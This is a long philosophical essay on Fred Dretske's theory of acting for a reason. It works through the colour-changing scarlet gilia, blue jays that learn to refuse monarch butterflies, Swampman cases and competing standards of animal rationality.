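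They also considered whether the birds were leaving because the flowers had faded, rather than the other way round. Awkward Botany describes their evidence against this. Another plant with red, tubular flowers full of nectar was still available on the mountain while the birds were migrating. The scarlet gilia also changed when it produced nectar, presumably to suit the moths, which are more active in the evening.

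Later experiments complicate the idea that pale flowers attract moths. *Context-dependent reproductive isolation mediated by floral scent and color* describes tests with wild hawkmoths on the scarlet gilia and a close relative. Moths were drawn by indole, a scent that the relative produces and the scarlet gilia does not. White flowers did not draw more moths, but moths that had already arrived were more likely to probe the flowers if they were white. The pale colour may therefore help mainly by getting nearby moths to feed. Changing colour would still benefit the plant, though in a slightly different way from the one people usually cite.

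Dretske (2004) cites Paige and Whitham's work through a report in *Scientific American*, but he had already used the plant in a 1999 essay, whose main passages Bauer (2007) quotes in *Normativity without Artifice*. In that essay, he argues that behaviour is purposeful only if thought controls it. A creature that both thinks and acts doesn't necessarily meet this condition, because "the thinking must explain the doing". He complains that botanists give in to temptation when they write that the plant changes colour "in order to" attract pollinators. Nothing in the plant justifies the phrase, he argues, because the plants "would change color whether or not their behavior succeeded in attracting pollinators".

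### Would the flowers change colour anyway?

Awkward Botany reports that the flowers do not change colour where the hummingbirds stay, which seems to count against Dretske. The plants may somehow respond to the absence of birds, perhaps because their flowers go unvisited. Or the populations may differ genetically, and the plants on Fern Mountain may pale at a certain time of year whatever the birds do. Botanists could find out which by keeping hummingbirds at a patch of plants that normally turn pale.

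Dretske's argument does not depend on the answer. Even if the plants stayed red for as long as the birds visited them, this would only show that the birds' departure triggers the change. The change succeeds if moths visit the flowers, which can only happen later. Paige and Whitham saw no flowers turn from light back to dark, and there is no evidence that a plant would darken again if the moths stayed away.

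A more serious problem is that people, too, do things whether or not they succeed. Bauer gives the example of a student who raises a hand to get the teacher's attention. That is still the purpose of raising it if the teacher never looks up. So the fact that the plant would change colour even when no moths came does not show that it does so without a purpose.

Dretske must mean that the plant would go on in the same way *however often* it failed. This does separate the plant from the man, who would sooner or later stop waving if taxis never stopped for him. The scarlet gilia flowers in only one season, so it cannot do better in a later year, and nothing suggests that it learns from failure while it is in flower. But even if a man waves at a taxi only once in his life, that wave is purposeful because he wants a taxi and thinks that waving will stop one. His readiness to give up is evidence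 that such thoughts control what he does, but it does not make the wave purposeful. The argument is therefore good evidence that no thought controls the flower's colour, but it does not show that only thought can make it true that something happens "in order to" bring about a result.

Ruth Millikan and other philosophers whom Bauer calls teleological realists think the phrase can be literally true of a plant. As with the seedling's bending, the function depends on past success. Turning pale got the plant's ancestors pollinated, so the function of the change is to attract moths, even on an evening when there are none. The Moon's gravity has no such function. It raises the tides, but it is not there in order to raise them, and it would not be failing if the oceans dried up.

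Bauer is also a realist but thinks this answer is incomplete. Some lineages survive and others die out, and it is not obvious why dying out should count as a failure rather than just something that happens. The psychologist William James argued similarly in 1890 that nothing about an organ is useful or harmful until some intelligence takes an interest in whether the animal survives. According to Bauer, Millikan's strategy is to refuse this kind of argument. She aims to give biologists the definition of function needed for their theories, and it does not have to match what people ordinarily mean by "purpose".

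If so, Dretske and Millikan can both be right, since "in order to" can state the function of the change without implying that the plant has a reason of its own. Dretske could hardly object to natural functions, since he accepts them when explaining representation, as Bauer points out. He needs them there because a state in an animal can misrepresent the world only if its function is to indicate something that it fails to indicate on this occasion, and usually no engineer has given it that function. His remark about "in order to" makes most sense as a denial that the plant is an agent.

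### Can selection or design supply reasons?

Accepting natural functions exposes Dretske to another objection. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, reports that Dennett asked in 1991 why learning has to connect an inner state to a behaviour, when evolution or a designer could also connect them. The scarlet gilia must have some inner state that correlates with the season and causes the change of colour, and its ancestors did well because of that correlation. This history looks much like the learning history that is supposed to give a trained rat its reason for acting.

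One defence of the learning requirement is that without it, plants and thermostats would be agents. Butlin calls this simple but unsatisfying, and it would not persuade Dennett, who treats the difference between thermostats and people as one of degree. Butlin also considers a suggestion, based on Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, that an agent must have some independence from the information that went into making it. This describes a difference between the rat and the flower, but Butlin thinks it does not fully justify the requirement. Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, argues that agency presupposes control and that control comes from learning. But a thermostat seems to control the temperature of a room without having learned anything, so Dennett could reject the second claim.

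Dretske's own reply, in *Explaining Behavior*, is that natural selection explains which plants exist, not why this one behaves as it does. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated the general point with a school that admits children to a class only if they can already read. The rule explains why everyone in the class can read, but Ann can read because her grandmother taught her. In the same way, the tastes of hawkmoths long ago may explain why Fern Mountain is covered with plants that turn pale, but this plant turns pale because of the genes it inherited and the way it grew. Learning is different because it changes an individual that already exists. The rat did not press the lever when the light came on, and now it does because of what happened to it in between.

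Karen Neander, a philosopher of biology, argued that the classroom is a misleading model, because natural selection does more than admit and exclude. When selection spreads one useful mutation through a population, there are many more plants in which a second mutation can build on the first. A complicated trait may need dozens of such steps, and without selection the right combination of genes would probably never have arisen in any plant. Selection would then help explain why this plant has the genes it has. Defenders of Dretske can answer that without selection this plant would not have existed at all, rather than existing with different genes, and another plant would have grown in its place. Whether that is right depends on whether a plant could have had different parents and still been the same plant, and it would be strange if the difference between having a reason and having none depended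 on that.

We can better defend the contrast by comparing what happens to the plant and the rat when their circumstances change. Suppose that the plants on Fern Mountain do respond to the time of year, and that the hummingbirds begin to stay until autumn. The inner state that used to indicate the birds' departure no longer does so, but it still makes each plant's flowers turn pale. The change in the birds' habits can alter this response only in later generations, through differences in how many seeds the plants leave. Now suppose that an experimenter stops giving the rat food for pressing the lever when the light is on. That same rat will gradually stop pressing the lever when the light comes on. What the inner state indicates therefore makes a difference to the individual rat, whereas it affects the plants only as a population. Dretske's reply succeeds to this extent, and we don't need to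 settle which plants would have existed if things had gone differently.

The reply does not work for designed things, however. If an engineer connects the strip in a thermostat because the strip indicates the temperature, this explains why that particular thermostat behaves as it does. Dretske has to rely instead on the point that the reasons belong to the engineer.

Dennett also argued against the idea that something built to serve another's ends cannot have reasons of its own. He imagined a man who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and has himself frozen in a capsule. To protect it for four hundred years, the man builds a robot that carries the capsule about, finds energy, moves away from danger and makes its own plans as conditions change. The robot's goals seem to be only borrowed from the man, but Dennett thought that our genes are in much the same position as he is, since natural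 selection shaped our bodies and brains as ways of preserving genes. If the robot cannot have reasons of its own because it was built to serve the man's ends, then people cannot have reasons of their own either.

Dretske can reply that people go on to learn after evolution has shaped them, and he thinks they acquire reasons of their own by learning. This is a reasonable answer, but it also applies to the robot if the robot learns during its four hundred years. Something with a designer could then have reasons, even if the designer cannot install them.

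A rat born, by a freak of development, with exactly the same brain connections as the trained rat is a harder case for Dretske. Both rats press the lever when the light comes on, but on his account only the trained rat does so for a reason, even though no examination of the two animals could tell them apart. The first seedling to bend towards light raised the same difficulty for historical accounts of goals. Both rats would also stop pressing if the food stopped coming, whereas the thermostat and the flower cannot adjust their behaviour in this way.

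## A bird that learns which butterflies to refuse

A blue jay that has never encountered a monarch butterfly will eat one eagerly. Monarch caterpillars feed on milkweed, which contains poisons called cardiac glycosides, and the adult butterflies keep these poisons in their bodies. The jay soon vomits, and from then on it refuses monarchs as well as viceroys, a different species with similar orange and black wings. Unlike the scarlet gilia, the jay has changed its behaviour because of something that happened to it, so it is a better candidate for having a reason of its own.

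### One bad meal

The biologist Lincoln Brower raised blue jays by hand, so he knew they had no experience of monarchs. Eating a single monarch was enough to put a jay off them, according to Why Evolution Is True's *Readers wildlife photos and a biology lesson* (2014). Science Friday's *The Case Of The Barfing Blue Jay* reports that one bird vomited several times about 12 minutes after its meal, expelling what might have been a lethal dose. After such a meal, a jay can refuse monarchs by sight alone.

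Brower also offered the birds viceroys. Jays that had never tasted a monarch ate them and wanted more, while jays that monarchs had made sick would not touch them. The refusal therefore came from the earlier meal, not from an inborn wariness of orange wings.

Biologists' conclusion that the viceroy is a tasty butterfly protected only by its looks is now doubtful. Northern Woodlands describes the viceroy as distasteful and notes that some of its food plants contain salicin, a bitter substance found in willow bark. The viceroy's taste also varies from place to place. Walla (2019), in *A Tasty Florida Butterfly Turns Sour*, reports on research led by Katy Prudic into viceroys that resemble the queen, another foul-tasting butterfly. In *Changing your taste*, the researchers explain that viceroys were more unpalatable and had stronger chemical defences where queens were scarce. The viceroys that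 Brower's untrained jays enjoyed may have been mild ones.

Stich (1990) points out in *Building Belief* that Dretske uses monarchs and viceroys as an example in *Explaining Behavior*. The example works best if the viceroy is harmless, because a jay that refuses a nasty-tasting one has made no mistake about what is good to eat. In what follows, the viceroys are harmless.

### How a sight comes to control a movement

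Before the jay encounters its first monarch, it already has an indicator, a visual state *C* that occurs when orange and black wings are in view. *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (Ludwig 1993) gives Dretske's strict definition, on which *C* indicates a condition *F* if, under certain fixed background conditions, *F* is certain to hold whenever *C* occurs.

P(*F* | *C*) = 1

Where there are no viceroys or other look-alikes, *C* indicates that a monarch is present. At first, *C* does nothing to keep the jay away from monarchs. After the jay eats one and gets sick, *C* makes it back away. Dretske calls this change recruitment. Learning has given *C* control over a movement, *M* (here, backing away), because of what *C* indicates. If *C* had occurred at the sight of a leaf instead, backing away whenever *C* occurred would not have kept the jay from eating another monarch.

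Butlin sets out Dretske's account as conditions for action. The system must have a type of internal state that correlates with a feature of its surroundings. It must learn to produce a certain output when it is in such a state, and the correlation must be part of why it learns this. A particular output is an action if one of these states causes it through the connection that was learned. The jay's refusal meets these conditions. Its vomiting may have saved its life but does not meet them, because the jay did not have to learn to vomit.

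Recruitment also gives *C* the function of indicating monarchs, so *C* now represents them. Since it also steers the bird, Dretske counts it as a belief, or at least a simple forerunner of one. Stich traces this idea to the philosophers Frank Ramsey and David Armstrong, who thought of beliefs as "maps by means of which we steer".

A thought can cause a movement without its content making any difference. Suppose a man wears scalp electrodes connected to a motor that lifts his arm whenever his brain is active enough. When he thinks hard about butterflies, the thought causes his arm to rise, but thinking equally hard about his tax return would do the same. Rupert, in *Representation and Mental Representation*, makes the point with an opera singer whose high note breaks a glass. The glass would have broken whatever her words meant. In the jay, by contrast, what *C* indicates helps to explain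 why *C* makes the bird back away, which is what Dretske requires when he says that "the thinking must explain the doing".

### Mistaking a viceroy for a monarch

On the strict definition, an indicator cannot be wrong. If viceroys also produce *C*, then *C* does not guarantee that a monarch is present, so it does not indicate monarchs. It indicates that a monarch *or* a viceroy is present, which is true whenever *C* occurs. Rupert's example is a person who sometimes mistakes horses for cows and has an inner state that both animals set off. The state indicates only that a cow or a horse is present.

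Learning is supposed to narrow this down. As Rupert explains Dretske's view, we should ask what made the behaviour succeed when the person was learning it. If fetching a milking stool succeeded because a cow was there, the state that prompted it acquires the function of indicating cows, and it misrepresents when a horse sets it off. Similarly, a monarch made the jay sick, so the jay's state acquires the function of indicating monarchs, and a jay that backs away from a viceroy has mistaken it for a monarch.

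But that butterfly was also a *poisonous* monarch, and an insect with orange and black wings. Lockery and Stich imagine a bird that has eaten several poisonous monarchs, a viceroy or two, and one monarch that happened to contain no poison. The bird learned only from the poisonous ones, so by Dretske's reasoning its state should represent only poisonous monarchs. Lockery and Stich find this hard to believe, since the bird cannot tell poisonous monarchs from harmless ones. Yet if the state represents everything that triggers it, the bird never makes a mistake.

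On a strict definition of indication, this bird's state does not indicate poisonous monarchs, because harmless butterflies also trigger it. Lockery and Stich use a looser definition that requires only a strong correlation. Insisting on the strict definition would not help Dretske much, since learning could not then have recruited the state *because* it indicates monarchs.

Stich adds a case in which it is unclear what the bird's inner state indicates. Birds of one species live across a region where viceroys are common at one end, become gradually rarer, and are absent at the other end. The birds' inner state indicates a monarch or a viceroy where viceroys are common, but only a monarch where they are absent. No principle determines where the change occurs. If a bird in the middle refuses one of the rare viceroys there, we cannot say whether it has made a mistake.

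The difficulty also arises without look-alikes. In another of Stich's examples, Clyde beats his dog, Fido, when he is drunk. Clyde fumbles with the door lock when he comes home drunk, and Fido has learned to hide in the basement when he hears the sound. Fido's inner state might represent the sound, the fumbling, Clyde's being drunk, Clyde's bad mood, or the beating that will follow if Fido stays where he is. Stich sees no way to decide which of these the state has the function of indicating.

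In *Indication and adaptation*, Godfrey-Smith (1992) concludes that Dretske's attempt to explain representation by combining correlation with function fails, though the failure suggests how to build a better theory. The problem may be less serious for the jay. Whether its state represents a monarch, a poisonous monarch or something that will make it sick, the jay is mistaken when it refuses a harmless viceroy. Only the broadest reading, on which the state represents anything with such wings, makes the bird infallible, and that reading leaves out the poison the bird learned from. The account can therefore allow for error even if it does not determine one exact content. People's beliefs are harder to explain this way because they can be very exact. As Lockery and Stich point out, Oedipus believed that it would be good to marry Jocasta but not that it would be good to marry his mother, though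 Jocasta was his mother.

### Wanting not to be sick

To explain why the jay refuses the butterfly, we need something the jay wants or wants to avoid, as well as its belief that the butterfly is a monarch. The belief alone does not favour refusal, since a collector with the same belief would reach for a net.

Dretske's account of desire is easiest to understand when an animal learns from a reward. In Butlin's example, a bird explores its surroundings, pecks at some red pellets, finds them palatable and learns to pick them out. The result of pecking, *R*, strengthens the link between seeing red pellets and pecking. Ludwig explains that, for Dretske, the bird's readiness to form such links is a "pure desire" for *R*. In this basic sense, an animal desires whatever result it is ready to be reinforced by. The jay learns from a punishment, so we have to reverse the account. Being sick weakens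 the link between seeing a monarch and eating it, and the jay's readiness to learn from sickness in this way is its aversion to being sick.

Dretske's account is unusual because it explains desire by what teaches the animal. The most widely held theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), is that to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to get it. The philosopher Timothy Schroeder developed Dretske's idea into a complete theory, on which an organism desires something if it uses representations of that thing to drive reward-based learning. Schroeder identifies the mechanism with the brain's dopamine system and distinguishes it from pleasure, partly because rats without a working reward system still seem to enjoy tastes. His theory implies that a creature unable to move or feel anything could have desires, as long as it could represent and learn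 in the right way, which the encyclopedia's entry accepts is likely to seem outlandish.

Learning requires both halves, because a jay that did not mind being sick would have no reason to stop eating monarchs even if it recognised them, and a jay that hated being sick but could not tell monarchs from moths could protect itself only by giving up both. But Dretske's two halves may not be enough for goal-intended behaviour, which requires the system to represent the end it wants. The jay's visual state represents the butterfly, but its aversion is a readiness to learn from sickness, which it could have without representing sickness beforehand. Schroeder's version is more demanding because it requires a representation of the thing desired.

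An agent's desire should show what reason the agent saw for acting as it did. Ludwig, citing the philosopher Dennis Stampe, also questions whether Dretske's account provides for this. An animal's readiness to learn from a result explains how it came to behave as it does, but does not show that the animal saw any reason to behave that way.

### What the content explains today

Suppose the jay eats a monarch on Monday and refuses another on Friday. On Friday, *C* makes the jay back away because of how its neurons are now connected. The critics who wanted Dretske to explain each particular movement would ask what the content of *C* contributes to this one.

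Ludwig argues that the content cannot even explain the wiring. *C* came to control the movement because it indicated monarchs on Monday, before it represented anything. It acquired the function of indicating monarchs only once it had that control, so the function cannot explain how it gained control.

In reply, Dretske suggested that content explains behaviour by pointing to this past indication. Ludwig asks why we shouldn't just mention the past indication, and poses a dilemma. Suppose that "*C* represents monarchs" means that *C* came to control some movement because it indicated monarchs. Then explaining the refusal by *C*'s content amounts to saying that *C* controls the movement because of the fact that *C* controls some movement because it indicated monarchs. This treats the existence of an explanation as if it were a cause. Suppose instead that "*C* represents monarchs" just means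 that *C* indicated them in the past. The explanation then works, but almost everything that has existed for a while has indicated something, so almost everything would be a representation.

The circle in the first half of the dilemma may be less vicious than it looks. A doctor can explain a patient's red skin by saying that it is sunburn. Sunburn is by definition damage caused by the sun, so this explanation also has a cause built into it, but it is still informative because it rules out a scald or an allergy. In the same way, saying that the jay takes the butterfly for a monarch traces its refusal to monarchs rather than, say, to the dish they came in. Dretske's reply therefore shows why it is useful to cite content, but not that content affects what the jay does on Friday.

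Dretske seems to have accepted this. In *Mental Causation* (1999), he grants that meaning depends on things outside the head, while causing depends on what is inside, and he denies that reasons cause the behaviour they explain. This denial is less strange given his definition of behaviour. If the refusal is *C*'s causing *M*, then *C* is part of the refusal and cannot also be its cause. Even so, the denial takes him far from the causal view of reasons he started with.

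Ludwig notes, drawing on work by the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, that neuroscience, like psychology, can explain how the jay's brain came to be wired as it is, as well as what happens when the jay sees a butterfly. The poison irritated the gut, signals reached the brain, and certain connections changed. Lockery and Stich object that no description of circuits will explain why one hungry bird avoids viceroys while another of the same species eats them. To explain that, we need to know each bird's history and what its inner states were correlated with at the time. But a neuroscientist could include that history too, by describing it in terms of light, toxins and nerve cells.

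Ludwig argues that the two kinds of explanation don't compete. A desk's solidity explains why a computer doesn't sink through it. The electrical forces at the two surfaces also explain this, and the solidity depends on them. Reasons might depend on the brain in a similar way. Lalor (1997), in *It Is What You Think*, questions the assumption behind the worry, namely that a mental state's power to cause things must depend only on its physical make-up. Either approach would give content a part in Friday's refusal without requiring Dretske's claim that a reason explains how the animal came to be wired as it is.

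### What one meal can teach

Dretske's account also requires that the brain contain identifiable indicators and areas that produce particular movements, and that learning connect them selectively. Lockery and Stich compared these requirements with what neuroscientists knew in the late 1980s. The best evidence came from *Aplysia*, a sea slug that pulls in its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout. More than 20 sensory neurons respond to touches on the siphon. When experimenters repeatedly activated one of these neurons while shocking the slug's tail, that neuron came to produce a stronger withdrawal, but a neuron they had not paired with the shock did not. The learning took place at the junction between the sensory neuron and the motor neuron, much as one would expect from Dretske's account.

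The slug differs from Dretske's picture in two ways, and Lockery and Stich think neither is serious. First, the slug strengthened an existing connection, whereas the electrician ran a new wire in the thermostat. The important question is still why this connection became stronger and not another. Second, the shock came whatever the slug did, while in Dretske's main examples the result depends on the animal's own act. In both the slug and Dretske's main examples, though, a particular indicator gains control because of what it indicates.

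The jay is harder to fit to the account. Sickness begins several minutes after the meal, when the butterfly is no longer in sight, so the bird needs some way of connecting the sickness to the butterfly. It also learns from a single meal. Saying that *C* gained control because it indicates monarchs suggests that the jay is responding to a reliable correlation, but the jay has met only one instance. If an untrained jay had eaten a harmless viceroy and then fallen ill from something else, it might well have learned to refuse the same butterflies, and its state would have gained control through a coincidence.

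A defender can answer that this isn't what happened to Brower's jays, since the monarch did make them sick. On Rupert's version of the account, we also look at each occasion of learning separately and identify what was present that made the difference. This saves the claim that the jay learned about monarchs, but the reliability of the indicator now explains less than Dretske suggested. It explains why such quick learning is useful to jays in general, which seems more like an explanation of why the ability evolved.

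Learning to avoid something can also keep an animal from discovering that the danger has gone. A rat that no longer gets food for pressing a lever finds this out by pressing it, but a jay that always refused monarchs would never find out if they stopped being poisonous. Its behaviour could go on unchanged for as long as the scarlet gilia's, though the jay could still learn better if hunger drove it to try one.

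### A jay made by lightning

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by pure chance, producing an exact physical double of a man. Philosophers call the double Swampman. In a similar thought experiment, lightning produces a double of one of Brower's trained jays. The double backs away at once when shown a monarch, though it has never eaten a butterfly or been sick. On Dretske's account, nothing has recruited its inner states, so they represent nothing and the bird has no reason to refuse. The rat born with a trained rat's brain connections was a milder case, because it had ancestors and the double jay has none.

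Many people find it incredible that Swampman would have no thoughts. Ludwig asks us to imagine learning that somebody, perhaps oneself, came into existence five minutes ago. We would still explain what that person did by citing reasons, so when we ask why people act as they do, we do not seem to be asking about their distant past. To accommodate philosophers who think that thoughts require a history of contact with the world, Ludwig allows the person thirty years of it, provided that the person's dispositions did not come from recruitment.

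Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, sets out how defenders of history-based theories reply. Suppose a man has a heart attack just as lightning produces his double, who clutches his chest in the same way. Something is wrong with the man, because his heart is failing to do what hearts evolved to do. Nothing in the double's past determines what the pump in his chest is for, so it is not failing to do anything. His inner states likewise have no function, so they cannot be wrong, and a state that cannot be wrong does not represent anything. These philosophers add that their theory is empirical, so intuitions about bizarre cases should count for little against it.

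Dretske cannot easily dismiss such intuitions. Rupert thinks that theorists who posit representations to explain experimental results are free to define them however the science requires. But he notes that Dretske distanced himself from this kind of science and wanted to support everyday explanations that appeal to belief and desire. Dretske set out to defend Fred's confidence that he knows why he went to the kitchen, and Fred would be just as confident if he had come into existence five minutes ago.

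Lalor takes a middle position, on which Swampman's states have no content at first but can acquire it very quickly. Suppose he appears with his hand already moving, as if to shoo a fly. He will soon stop if there is no fly, but if there is one, he will follow it with his eyes and keep waving. Lalor thinks that by then Swampman's states are about the fly, because contact with it keeps his behaviour going. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander hold the stricter view that Swampman, without an evolutionary past, cannot even learn and can only do something that looks like learning.

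The ability to learn may matter more for agency than having learned. The best argument for distinguishing a trained rat from a flower was that the rat itself would adjust if its circumstances changed, and the lightning-made jay would adjust exactly as the original would. A reason to deny that the jay is an agent would have to come from the argument about error, and if Lalor is right, brief contact with real butterflies might be enough to answer that argument.

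### Plans longer than one step

Hilbert argues in *Content, intention, and explanation* that even if Dretske can explain a single brief behaviour, such as a bird refusing a butterfly, he still has trouble explaining long, coherent sequences of behaviour. In some of these sequences, each step contributes to a goal. In others, a step makes sense only on the assumption that the goal will be reached, as when a man sells his winter coats because he is about to move to the tropics.

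Some sequences are coherent because of what Hilbert calls chaining, in which the animal's internal structure fits its environment so that one step leads to the next. When a bird builds a nest, for example, seeing a twig might make it pick the twig up, having the twig in its beak might make it fly to the nest, and seeing the nest might make it push the twig in. Dretske could explain each link separately. But Hilbert argues that chaining cannot account for every coherent sequence, and the man selling his coats seems to be an exception. Nothing about a coat triggers selling it, and he may never have sold one before.

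Ludwig finds a similar problem in single acts. If I believe that you have insulted me, I may do nothing, insult you back, hit you, or begin a long plot to ruin you, depending on what else I believe and want. So learning could not have recruited this belief to cause one particular movement. Dretske might say that learning recruits the belief to play a role in combination with other states. Ludwig doubts that reinforcement could do this, because reinforcement depends on the stimulation that reaches the animal, while the belief's role depends on what it and the other states are about.

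Learning can do more than Dretske's simplest examples suggest. Butlin describes machine learning methods that pass credit for a reward back through the steps that led to it, so a system can learn to take a step that brings no reward itself. This would cover a long sequence that an animal has practised, but not a plan that somebody carries out for the first time, or Fred's walk to the kitchen if his belief about the beer is new.

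A defender of Dretske could say that Fred learned his ideas of beer and of fridges, then combined them into a new belief. Learning would still be the source of the belief's content. But the content would no longer explain his walk in the way Dretske proposed, because Fred's past learning never connected this belief to any movement.

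## Dretske's minimal rationality compared with other standards

Dretske (2006), in *Minimal rationality*, asks whether animals do things for reasons at all, even poor ones. By this modest standard, the jay's refusal to eat a monarch can be rational even if the bird hasn't weighed the evidence and reached the right conclusion. The chapter appeared in *Rational Animals?*, whose contributors use "rational" in several different ways, so the same behaviour can pass one contributor's test and fail another's.

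### What the standard requires

On Dretske's account, an animal acts for a reason if it has an inner state that represents something, and what the state represents helps explain its behaviour. The animal need not have good reasons, think about its reasons, or benefit from acting on them.

One of the chapter's examples is the blink reflex. A blink protects the eye, so there is usually a good reason to blink. But people blink at a hand waved in front of their face even when they are certain it won't touch them. Their beliefs about the danger make no difference, so those beliefs do not explain the blink.

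Dretske also discusses thermostats, the scarlet gilia, and birds that avoid poisonous-looking butterflies. In each, something inside registers a condition and produces a response. Only the birds meet his standard for minimal rationality, because only they learned their response.

The test applies to particular behaviours, not to whole animals. A logician blinks for no more reason than a jay does.

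Melis and Monsó (2023), in *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?*, explain why philosophers care about this kind of standard. When a woman catches a ball, physiology explains each small adjustment of her muscles, and natural selection explains why people can catch things at all. Her desire to catch the ball and her belief about where it is also explain why she moves as she does, and only this explanation describes what she is doing from her own point of view. Philosophers who argue about animal rationality usually have this kind of explanation in mind.

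The talk handout *Are Humans the only Rational Animals?* classes Dretske's standard as unreflective. To meet an unreflective standard, an animal must be sensitive to the relevant facts but need not assess them as reasons. According to the handout, anyone who denies that animals are rational in this sense must deny either that they have states such as beliefs and desires or that they act on them. However, Dretske must require more than sensitivity to facts in order to exclude seedlings, which are sensitive to the direction of light.

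Catching a ball also raises a problem for Dretske. A fielder's fingers close at the right moment because, over years of catching, certain visual states came to control them. This looks like recruitment, so each small adjustment might count as something the fielder does for a reason. Dretske could accept this, since skilled movements are things people do. But then he wouldn't be drawing the line where Melis and Monsó do, between what a person does and what happens in the person's muscles.

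### Is it enough for agency?

Butlin treats the account in Dretske's earlier writings as a theory of minimal agency, that is, of the most basic difference between agents and everything else. People make plans, work together, feel emotions and reflect on their motives, but Butlin thinks none of these is essential to agency. On this view, a jay that has learned not to eat monarch butterflies is an agent.

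That is plausible if we use "agent" in one of its weaker senses. The jay, unlike a seedling, does something because of how it takes things to be. But the spider walking across a table also seems to act, and it may never have learned to walk. Passing Dretske's test is therefore stronger evidence for agency than failing it is against. Passing also doesn't show whether the animal can choose between goals or reflect on its desires, as agents in the stronger senses can.

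### Process, consistency and fitness

The behavioural ecologist Alex Kacelnik distinguishes three meanings of "rational" in another chapter of *Rational Animals?*, and each belongs to different disciplines.

Philosophers and psychologists usually call an animal's belief or action rational if the animal arrived at it by reasoning. Kacelnik's example is Betty, a captive New Caledonian crow who bent a straight piece of wire into a hook and used it to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube. Betty may have worked out what shape she needed, or she may have been adapting a habit, since biologists later found that wild-caught crows of the same species bend twigs when they make tools. Hegarty (2025), in *Practically Rational Animals*, argues that animals capable of innovating by reasoning about means and ends are probably self-conscious, which would include Betty if she reasoned her way to the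 hook.

Economists ask whether an animal's choices are consistent, whatever process produced them. Choices are consistent if one could give each option *x* a number *u*(*x*), called its utility, such that the animal always picks the available option with the highest number. If an animal picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, no such numbers exist, because they would have to satisfy

*u*(A) > *u*(B) > *u*(C) > *u*(A)

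Adding a new option should not change the order of preference among the old ones either. Wild rufous hummingbirds seem to break this rule. Experimenters let them choose between artificial flowers whose nectar varied by different amounts, and the birds' preferences between two kinds of flower depended on whether a third kind was also available. Such results need careful interpretation because an animal's needs can change between choices. For example, a bird can avoid a gamble when it is well fed and take the same gamble when it is starving without being inconsistent.

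Biologists ask whether behaviour maximises fitness. Kacelnik calls this standard biological rationality, and it too does not depend on the process that produces the behaviour. Starlings, for example, can walk or fly to food, and flying is faster but takes much more energy. Melis and Monsó report that the birds walk when the food is very close and otherwise fly, which roughly maximises their net gain of energy. Energy is only a stand-in for fitness, but a reasonable one for a small bird that has to eat often.

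Melis and Monsó object that the standards of economic and biological rationality are too easy to meet. An addict who obtains as much of a drug as possible is economically rational, and even a digestive system could be. The addict is not biologically rational, but every successful plant is.

They also think that biological rationality entails economic rationality, since an animal that maximises fitness is maximising something. Berg and Gigerenzer (2006), in *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?*, instead conclude from work by Kacelnik and colleagues that obeying the economists' axioms is neither necessary nor sufficient for adaptive behaviour. The addict shows why it isn't sufficient. It may not be necessary either, because a simple rule for choosing flowers can serve a hummingbird well in a meadow and still produce inconsistent choices in an experiment. The disagreement depends partly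 on whether "maximising fitness" means making the best possible choice every time or following the rule that does best overall in the animal's usual surroundings.

Like the philosophers and psychologists in Kacelnik's scheme, Dretske is interested in what produces behaviour, but he doesn't require reasoning. He doesn't require consistency either. A hummingbird might visit each flower for a reason even though no single ranking of flowers fits all its visits.

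### Being well suited and having a reason

Biological and minimal rationality are independent. The table gives an example of each combination, in which the behaviour is judged by how well it suits the circumstances on that one occasion.

| | Done for a reason | Not done for a reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Well suited to the circumstances** | A trained jay refuses a poisonous monarch | A seedling bends towards the light |
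| **Badly suited to the circumstances** | A trained jay refuses a harmless viceroy | Darwin jumps back from a snake behind glass |

In *The Expression of the Emotions in Man and Animals* (1872), Darwin describes putting his face close to the thick glass in front of a puff adder at the London Zoo, determined not to start back if the snake struck. It struck, and he leapt a yard or two backwards. Darwin knew that he was safe and wanted to stay where he was, so both his belief and his desire favoured standing still. Jumping away from a striking snake is usually a good idea, but here the glass already protected him.

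The jay that refuses a viceroy also gains nothing, since it misses a meal. It differs from Darwin because its own information about the butterfly controls what it does, though here that information is wrong. So an agent's own reason need not be true. No fact about the viceroy favours refusing it, but the jay's reason is that the butterfly is a monarch, which would favour refusing it if true.

Whether the refusal is a mistake in the biologist's sense is less clear. The jay cannot tell the two butterflies apart, so it can only eat all of them or refuse all of them. Suppose a proportion *q* of them are poisonous, eating a poisonous one does harm *h*, and eating a harmless one brings a benefit *b*. Refusing them all is better on average if

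*qh* > (1 − *q*)*b*

If the harm of eating a poisonous butterfly is nine times the benefit of eating a harmless one, refusing is the better policy as long as more than one in ten of these butterflies is poisonous. So refusing this viceroy can be part of a policy that maximises fitness, even though it wastes this meal. The same is true of jumping away from snakes, which is why the table needs a separate assessment of each occasion.

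Mistaking one thing for another does not by itself put a case in the left-hand column. A frog will snap at a small dark pellet as it would at a fly, and its error looks much like the jay's. But if the frog's response to small moving specks is innate rather than learned, then on Dretske's account the frog has no reason to snap, even when the speck is a fly. Anyone who thinks natural selection can supply reasons would put both the frog's successes and its errors in the left-hand column.

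Butterfill would instead divide the left-hand column, and reserves "done for reasons" for actions that happen because the agent *takes* them to be reasonable. An action can also happen because it is in fact reasonable, even if the agent is unaware of having a reason. A trained jay's refusal to eat a monarch seems to be an example, since nothing suggests the jay has a view about whether refusing is reasonable. The division fits the jay's refusal of a viceroy less neatly, because that refusal is reasonable only given how things look to the bird.

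### How much a believer has to infer

Cherniak (1981) used the phrase "minimal rationality" before Dretske, but with a different meaning. In *Minimal Rationality*, it refers to how rational a creature has to be to have beliefs and desires at all.

We predict what people will do by assuming that they are rational. If Fred wanted a beer and believed there was one in the fridge, but these states never led him to do or conclude anything suitable, it would be hard to see why we should call them a desire and a belief. Some philosophers went much further and assumed that an agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs, which no finite creature could do. Even checking that one's beliefs are consistent can be hopeless by the obvious method of writing out a truth table. A table for 100 independent statements has 2<sup>100</sup> lines, and a machine that checked a billion lines a second would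 need about 40 trillion years to finish.

Cherniak therefore looks for a standard between perfect rationality and none. An agent must draw some of the sound inferences that would be useful to it, though it need not draw all of them, and it must sometimes remove contradictions from its beliefs. People who are forgetful, careless or bad at logic can still meet this standard.

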